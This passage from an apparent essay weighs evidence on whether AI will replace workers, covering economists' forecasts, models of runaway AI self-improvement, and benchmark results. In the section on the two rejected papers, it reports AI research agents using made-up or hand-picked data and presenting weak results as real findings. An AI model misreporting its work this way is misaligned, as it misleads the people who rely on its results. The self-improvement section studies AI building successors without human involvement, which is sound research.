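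Narayanan grants that a company could achieve self-improvement in the lab. But a company's claim to have done so could mean only that a language model proposed many small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, much as simpler programs have done for years. It could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan expects the near-term version to help mainly with things a computer can check, such as a model's speed and efficiency. He doubts that it will supply creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. He admits that his explanations for AI's lack of creativity are hypotheses, and that "normal technology" is the right framework unless and until there is some discontinuity.

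The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came after his keynote and counts somewhat against his doubts about creativity, although a mathematical proof is just the sort of result that others can check.

Narayanan also points to limits other than creativity. Like Clark, he expects clinical trials to hold back new treatments, since they often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He adds that precise weather forecasts a year ahead may be impossible for any intelligence. Both examples limit what AI could achieve, but they protect workers less than he suggests, because a machine can replace a claims clerk just by doing the clerk's job reliably enough for less money.

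Narayanan also expects people to improve along with their tools. He thinks how well we do a task is usually limited by our learning and tools, and rarely by our biology. He therefore believes that people working with AI can outperform AI working alone.

The history of chess complicates this argument. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, many people hoped that a strong player with a computer would keep beating a computer alone. The economist Daniel Susskind points out that it's no longer clear the human adds anything. Law firms may take much longer to reach that point, because chess has fixed rules and an obvious winner, but Narayanan doesn't give a strong reason why they never would. He acknowledges that in "some distant future" people may no longer be able to keep up.

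### Acemoglu's small forecast and his large warning

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over the next ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. According to elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, he still puts the gain at 0.55% over the whole decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated, which implies an average saving of about 11% per task. A Fortune interview reposted by MEXC, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), gives the rise in GDP as 1% or 1.5%.

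Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method in 2024 but drew on other studies, and their middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year. That comes to about 7% over ten years, or 13 times Acemoglu's figure. They also estimated the gain if AI matched the productivity booms that followed electrification and the spread of computers, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies can therefore reach very different forecasts.

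The decade isn't over, so neither forecast has failed. Acemoglu's inputs look dated because they predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own. In March 2026 he accepted that agents had advanced faster than expected, but said they still lacked reliability and judgement, according to Bug.hr's *Nobelovac upozorava*. The same kind of multiplication gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% by 2030 in the modest Anthropic scenario, so his forecast is slightly below the bottom of that range. Aghion and Bunel's forecast implies about 4% by 2030, a little above the substantial scenario. Acemoglu wrote in July that AI's gains had yet to appear in the productivity statistics. That favours his forecast so far, but the extra 0.7 points a year that Aghion and Bunel predict would be easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

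In October 2026 he gave the German magazine Der Spiegel a much darker view. If we even come close to a superintelligence that does everything better than any person, he said, there will be no labour market, only room for craftsmen, specialised engineers and entrepreneurs, according to *La advertencia desesperada de un premio nobel sobre la IA* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Life.ru's *Работы не будет* has "workers" instead of "craftsmen", which greatly changes who would still have a job. He expected the threat to arise within ten years, though not today or tomorrow, according to Татар-информ's *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ*.

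The 0.55% forecast assumes that AI remains limited and spreads slowly, while the warning describes what would follow if developers came close to their stated goal. Someone who gave developers a 10% chance of coming that close could publish 0.55% as the most likely outcome and still worry far more about the less likely one. As late as September, Acemoglu was saying that AI was still far from superhuman. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) records that in October he suggested AI labs might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

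Different premises don't fully explain the change, however. In January 2024 he told Bellikli and Fras (2024), in *Economist Daron Acemoğlu*, that AI would not lead to mass unemployment in the next two decades. That is hard to reconcile with a threat to the whole labour market within ten years.

The warning also depends on more than very capable machines, because in Restrepo's model people stay employed even when machines can do all work. For the labour market to disappear, wages would have to fall below what people would accept, or something else would have to stop employers from hiring. Acemoglu wants developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, such as a tool that shows a teacher which students are likely to struggle. He concedes that this conflicts with the industry's financial interests.

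### New work since 1940

*AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) describes how each wave of technology destroyed one kind of expertise and created demand for another. Factories made the skills of artisans such as handloom weavers obsolete, then needed machinists, typists and telephone operators. Computers took over much of this rule-following work. They also made doctors, lawyers and engineers more valuable, because these professionals could spend less time finding information and more time making decisions. But many former office and factory workers ended up competing for low-paid jobs in cleaning, food service and care.

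The best evidence that new work replaces old is *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which combines eight decades of new job titles with US census records and patents. Autor and colleagues found that most current employment is in job specialties that appeared after 1940. The investment firm Apollo charted their data in *60% of today’s workers are employed in occupations that didn’t exist* (2024) and put the share at 60%.

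The headline version of this finding needs two qualifications. The data end in 2018, so "today's workers" are those of eight years ago. Many of the specialties are also new branches of old occupations. An electrician from 1940, for example, would recognise a good part of a wind-turbine technician's work.

Autor and colleagues also used patents to separate inventions that help people in an occupation from inventions that do their tasks for them. The first kind raised demand for workers and the second lowered it. Their results suggest that the harm from automation has grown over the last four decades while the benefit from helpful inventions has not, which makes the recent record less encouraging than the 60% figure.

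Autor thinks AI could reverse what computers did to the middle class. Because AI learns from examples, it can pick up judgement that programmers could never write down as rules. It might guide people with some training through decisions that now require a doctor or a lawyer. He calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". It would also make expertise less scarce, and Autor thinks scarcity is part of why experts earn so much. For example, the median air traffic controller earned $132,250 in 2022, while the median crossing guard, who also prevents collisions, earned $33,380.

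He is more certain that rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs, because birth rates have fallen so far. But we can use birth rates to predict only how many people will look for work, not how many workers employers will want once machines can do more.

### Who would do the new tasks

Susskind doubts that any fixed boundary separates human work from machine work. He uses the term "task encroachment" for machines' gradual, unpredictable but relentless advance into tasks that only people used to do. Economists including Autor once thought machines could do routine tasks but not tasks that depend on unspoken know-how. Autor now describes AI as learning that know-how from examples.

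Autor and colleagues give a partial answer by criticising research that assumes automation leaves people with less and less to do from a fixed list of tasks, when the list has kept growing. But that doesn't answer Chace's objection that the new work needn't go to people. People got most of the new work in the past, when engineers had to build or program a machine for each job.

People might still have a head start on new tasks, since AI learns from examples and a new task has few. How much that helps depends on how long it lasts. If 60% of workers were in new kinds of work after 78 years, roughly 1% of workers moved into new work each year. At that rate, about 40% of workers would have jobs too new for machines if machines took 40 years to learn each new job, but only about 5% would if machines took five years. Everyone else would have to compete with machines on cost. New work might appear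 faster if more people needed it, but if machines learned it before people did, it might never become a human job.

Narayanan expects much of the new work to involve directing and checking machines. He compares future office workers to crane operators, who control the machine while it does the heavy lifting. He thinks perhaps half the papers at AI conferences should be about evaluating AI, and he imagines scientists who specialise in working out why an AI system's solution is correct. His favourite comparison is with ships, where rowers gave way to the many specialists who steer and run a modern vessel. But a galley could need well over a hundred rowers, while a large container ship often sails with a crew of about 20, so total employment at sea depends on how many more ships there are.

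He considers evaluation very hard to automate because it requires judgement and because each new capability creates more to evaluate. He may be right for a long time, but part of his argument is about what people should allow. He opposes automated peer review because it would give AI control over the direction of research, and he wants policy to prevent AI from owning and running companies. Such limits would protect jobs only while they remained in force, as would a rule that a person must approve each experiment.

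Even if enough new work appears, many workers may struggle to move into it. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Gimbel said the pressing question is how painful the shock will be. As Autor explained to Mounk in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, his research on competition from Chinese imports showed how much lasting damage a rapid loss of career jobs can do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Korinek doubts that AGI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, which eventually rewarded workers. Even then, Autor notes, productivity surged for five decades before working-class living standards began to rise, so a weaver who lost his trade at 30 would have been about 80 by that time.

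## Whether AI research speeds itself up enough to run away

Narayanan's timetable gives people decades to find new work. A sudden leap in what machines can do would give them far less time, and the usual reason for expecting one is Good's intelligence explosion. People who argue about it often run three claims together:

- AI helps with AI research.
- AI research is getting faster.
- The speed-up sustains itself, so progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added people or computers.

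According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the start of Good's loop, in which machines design ever better machines. Others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets, which made accounting faster but didn't set off a cycle of improvement in spreadsheets themselves.

### The condition for a runaway

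Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the stock of computers stays the same. Let S be the efficiency of the software, so that when S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what happens next from a model of research that Jones published in 1995. It takes three assumptions:

- Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that the computers can run.
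- Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. Because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, λ is at most one.
- Ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the percentage improvement from the same research effort shrinks by a factor of 2^β.

In suitable units of time, S then improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1+x), where x = λ − β

So x is the gain from extra research ability minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, x is 0.2, and each doubling of S takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If x is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows the effect on a technology whose first doubling takes six months.

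| x | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In the top row, the doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5 months and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only about 46 months in total, so S becomes infinite in a little under four years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen, since some limit would stop it first. But by month 42, S would already have grown 100,000-fold and would be doubling ten times as fast as at the start.

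Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching such a date. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate rises in step with the number of doublings so far, so the time each doubling takes shrinks roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so S stays finite forever. Nordhaus's economic singularity is of this kind.

### Experiments on limited compute

The example above counts only researchers, but AI research also uses a great deal of compute to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

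If researchers and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling the researchers multiplies research effort by only about 1.4 (the square root of two), because each researcher has half as many experiments. That cuts λ from 0.8 to 0.4. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, so x falls from 0.2 to −0.2, which moves us from the top row of the table to the bottom one. If experiments are a weak link in the Jones and Tonetti sense, x keeps falling as the number of AI researchers grows.

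In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. If doubling S doubles the number of experiments that the same computers can run, λ goes back to 0.8 and progress again runs away. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, better algorithms won't let them run many more experiments.

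On 28 September 2026, the research institute GovAI published the best-known paper on this question, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

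Their main evidence concerns r, the returns to research effort. In the notation above, r is λ/β, so it is above one exactly when x is above zero. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The example with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6 gives an r of 1.33, which is within that range. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

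Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many things could prevent such an explosion. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause one if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but such experiments may reveal little about what works in frontier models. Chan and colleagues also have no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

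The estimates of r are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At exactly one, progress would neither speed up nor slow down, even if nothing were in short supply. But they also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that figure would raise r to about 2.1, so the uncertainty ranges from no acceleration to very fast acceleration.

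### The time a training run takes

Ord emphasises another limit, which he calls the generation time: the time one AI system takes to build a better one. He shows that S can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it cannot fall below some minimum, S stays finite at every date, however much each system improves on the last.

Large training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the example with x at 0.2, the time per doubling falls to three months after five doublings, at around month 23. If each later doubling had to wait for a three-month training run, S would grow 16-fold a year from then on, which is extraordinarily fast but is steady exponential growth. By month 46, efficiency would be about 200 times its month-23 level rather than infinite.

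Developers can get better models sooner by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training, or by making training itself more efficient. Nobody has shown how much time either would save.

### How much of the research AI does

AI clearly helps with AI research. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few percent in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so the company also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level supervision from people. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact number may be unreliable.

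Even if the 26% figure is correct, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger.

OpenAI makes a similar claim. Lermen (2026) recounts that Pachocki predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built the intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. That is a fair description of an intern, but much of the difficulty of research is in working out a well-defined task.

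Other evidence from OpenAI is less impressive. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads the company's chart of results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that take experienced people hours or days to solve.

The TasteVal test, from P-Zero Research, is meant to measure scientific judgement. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes eight exercises based on the everyday work of AI developers, including fine-tuning a model and preparing its training data, with 24 human experts for comparison. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. AI's "experimental research taste" had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting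 the results, but people had already chosen the problems. The human baseline can't be very precise, because there were only eight tasks and an average of three experts for each.

In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He later revised his forecast, partly because of TasteVal and the year's mathematical results, and wrote that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. This forecast is about when it becomes possible, and a company could have the ability but hold back from using it.

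### Two rejected papers

AI agents looked less capable in a test that gave them whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing credits, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

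The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. One got an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other got 1.

The agents had started well, proposing directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small data sets, some of them made up or hand-picked, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of the model budget unspent.

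The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds of comments, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents needed to redesign the study, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, which could have biased their grades. The result also suits the view of AI held by Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the test. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably wasn't specific to Claude or its setup.

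A bigger problem is that there were only two papers, and an agent that succeeded half the time would fail at both a quarter of the time. An agent could also be useful even if it rarely succeeded. Each run used less than $1,500 of its model budget, so if one attempt in 50 produced a good paper, each success would cost under $75,000 in model use. The company would then have to find the good paper, and AI reviewers that can recognise a bad one might do much of that sorting.

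These rejections are hard to reconcile with TasteVal, where AI did well at the same kind of judgement that these agents failed at. Part of the explanation may be that Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, and at TasteVal's rate of improvement a few months would matter. A model may also be able to choose sensibly in a short exercise but still make poor choices over six days, when nobody tells it that an approach has failed.

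### Whether research is getting faster

A company can automate much of its research without getting results much sooner, for instance if the automated part wasn't the bottleneck. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, reported no sustained doubling in the company's rate of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

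Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. They also cite an influential 2025 study in which AI tools reduced engineers' productivity.

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused it, either. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth would have sped up progress even if the models had been no help.

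Even if AI does speed up research, the pace may not keep increasing. If a new model doubled the pace of research and the models it led to were no better at research, the pace would double once and stay there. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters about a larger change, in which the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%.

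### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, have made the most direct attempt to check whether AI research speeds itself up enough to run away. They ask whether better models now raise research productivity enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests. In past models, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at one, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort to arrive as quickly as the last. So the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

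The actual return seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies hadn't clearly shown by then that AI helped engineers. If we take the staff's fourfold gain at face value, it comes to about 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, and the next doubling takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

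This is a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction:

- The fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research also needs compute. If people account for a third of the cost, as one estimate for training models suggests, total research effort rose only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.
- The average may hide a late jump. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent return is about 19% a point, which is over the threshold.
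- If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and effort grows as assumed, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% is enough.

The conclusion that AI research doesn't yet speed itself up enough to run away is therefore reasonable but fragile. The return per point also seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a research project with people's, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

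AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much is spent running those systems. As an easier alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Assuming a fixed supply of computers is also only a way to isolate the effect of better software. In reality, better AI earns revenue that buys more computers. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak by itself, but the pace of construction limits its speed. Local opposition is another limit, and helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

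### What would run away

Even a runaway might not make machines better at most jobs. S in the equation at the start measures efficiency, and Ord points out that growth in S is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He treats this as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making the models smarter.

Efficiency gains alone would hurt the translator, who competes with a machine that costs $60 an hour. If running costs halved each time S doubled, five doublings, which take 23 months in the example, would bring the machine's cost below $2 an hour. The pump installer would be unaffected, because making a program cheaper to run doesn't enable it to install a pump.

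A runaway could also stop early because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage free would double overall efficiency, and the gains would end there. This is the weak-links formula applied inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Like Narayanan, they expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check, and less with the basic design of models.

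For the same reason, they think AI is more likely to improve rapidly first in "narrow" capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, than in all paid work. Farboodi and colleagues describe a version of this for the whole economy, in which a core of data-rich industries automates quickly and keeps producing data for its own use, while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

The gap between narrow and broad abilities might not last, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that optimizing a system for test scores could accidentally produce an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning on the job. The shortage of examples would then protect very little human work, even new kinds of work where people might otherwise have a head start.

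## Whether gains on tests amount to usefulness at work

If AI improves fastest at coding and mathematics, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, its best scores will come from the kinds of work that are easiest to test. An employer choosing between a machine and a person also needs to know how well the machine does the rest of the job and how much a usable result costs. By late 2026, some evidence on both showed results that were much less impressive than the test scores but were also improving.

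### How fast the scores have risen

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the person.

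GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, which is at least four doublings in about 13 months. From 2019 to 2025, each doubling took around seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task set at the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours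 or more, and estimated the human time for the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update METR published in November after adding much longer tasks to its tests. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes another demanding test, Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which the AI can run a program but can't see its code, and has to write its own version from scratch.

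Scores on other tests have risen just as steeply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On the setup that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%, but on a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The higher score still matters because an employer would want the better setup, but only the 62.7% is comparable with the March score. OpenAI also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI has declared saturated, meaning that it can no longer measure further progress.

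### How often a machine has to be right

An AI that fails half the time isn't much use to most employers. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

To get such figures, METR fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

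success rate = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a b of about 0.8. On that curve, it would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects them to grow at a similar pace.

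The length of a task explains only part of its difficulty. If GPT-5 made mistakes at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes instead of 25. Some fairly short tasks seem to be hard for it for other reasons. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its results therefore combine the two possibilities Narayanan described for an agent that scores 70%.

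Errors add up over a long job, as in the earlier 50-step example, so a person who catches them can be very valuable even when a machine does nearly all the work. Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 steps and a machine gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it processes only 36% of claims correctly. If a clerk catches and fixes four in five errors, each step comes out right 99% of the time, and 82% of claims are correct. The clerk would no longer be needed for this if the machine learned to catch its own errors equally well.

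A few errors are so expensive that an insurer can learn very little from an average success rate. Suppose the machine costs $3 a claim and the clerk costs $30, but the machine makes a $50,000 mistake once in every 1,000 claims and the clerk makes one once in every 10,000. Including mistakes, the machine costs $53 a claim and the clerk $35. In a trial of 100 claims, there is about a 90% chance that the machine would make no such mistake, so the insurer could easily choose wrongly.

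### What the tests leave out

METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A computer scores every answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The AI has nobody to cooperate or compete with, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Lee adds that real tasks connect to other tasks, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

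The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire could do in eight hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. The tests also leave out longer-term responsibility. They end once the computer has scored the AI agent's answer, whereas an engineer who takes a shortcut at work may have to repair it a year later.

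A machine that can't complete a clearly specified task is unlikely to manage a vague one, so the longer task horizons on METR's chart do remove an obstacle to AI replacing knowledge workers. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace them. But we can't tell from it how many other obstacles remain.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below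 the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be lower than being useful to METR, but the improvement is still some progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A model can also get smarter without becoming more helpful. In December, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had regressed in many forms of usefulness, and that he still mostly used Opus 5.5. This is one heavy user's opinion, but it concerns qualities that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

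### Real tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that employees give them. In November, an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimated success rates for tasks of two lengths. The last two rows of the table apply the type of curve METR uses to those rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
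|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By rough estimate, the length of task at which the agents succeeded half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length at which they succeeded four times out of five hardly changed. People can therefore look at the same company and disagree about the speed of progress, depending on which success rate they use.

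In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. He also finds that the gap is growing. In September he had read OpenAI's earlier chart of real tasks as flat, but the success rates in the new chart are hard to describe as flat.

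Part of the gap probably comes from how people measure the length of a task. Naam acknowledges that an expert may take as little as a tenth of the time METR's contractors need. If OpenAI's estimates assume that kind of expert, a 33-fold difference shrinks to about threefold. Employees may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that its figures depend partly on what staff choose to delegate, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

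Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. All of this is technical work at a company that builds coding agents, and its staff presumably know how to get good results from them, so agents would have a harder time in most other workplaces.

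### Work that clients have paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that real clients commissioned, in fields such as architecture, video animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety.

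Each AI agent receives the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. An agent passes only if a paying client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, so the record rose sixfold in less than a year. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later and may well do better. But even Fable 5 failed on about five projects in six, and the index includes only work people can do at a computer.

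The failures were sometimes hard to spot. For one project that included images of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and unusable. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The researchers also tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, though the judge still ranked the models in about the right order.

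These results also raise doubts about time horizons outside coding. In the index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer, and may even rise slightly. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. If that holds for paid work generally, a longer horizon in software is little help in predicting which other jobs machines will be able to do next.

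AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, than on the freelance projects. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience also completed. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that in 47% of cases, human graders preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to the professional's. That model dates from August 2025, when no agent could yet pass more than a few percent of the freelance projects.

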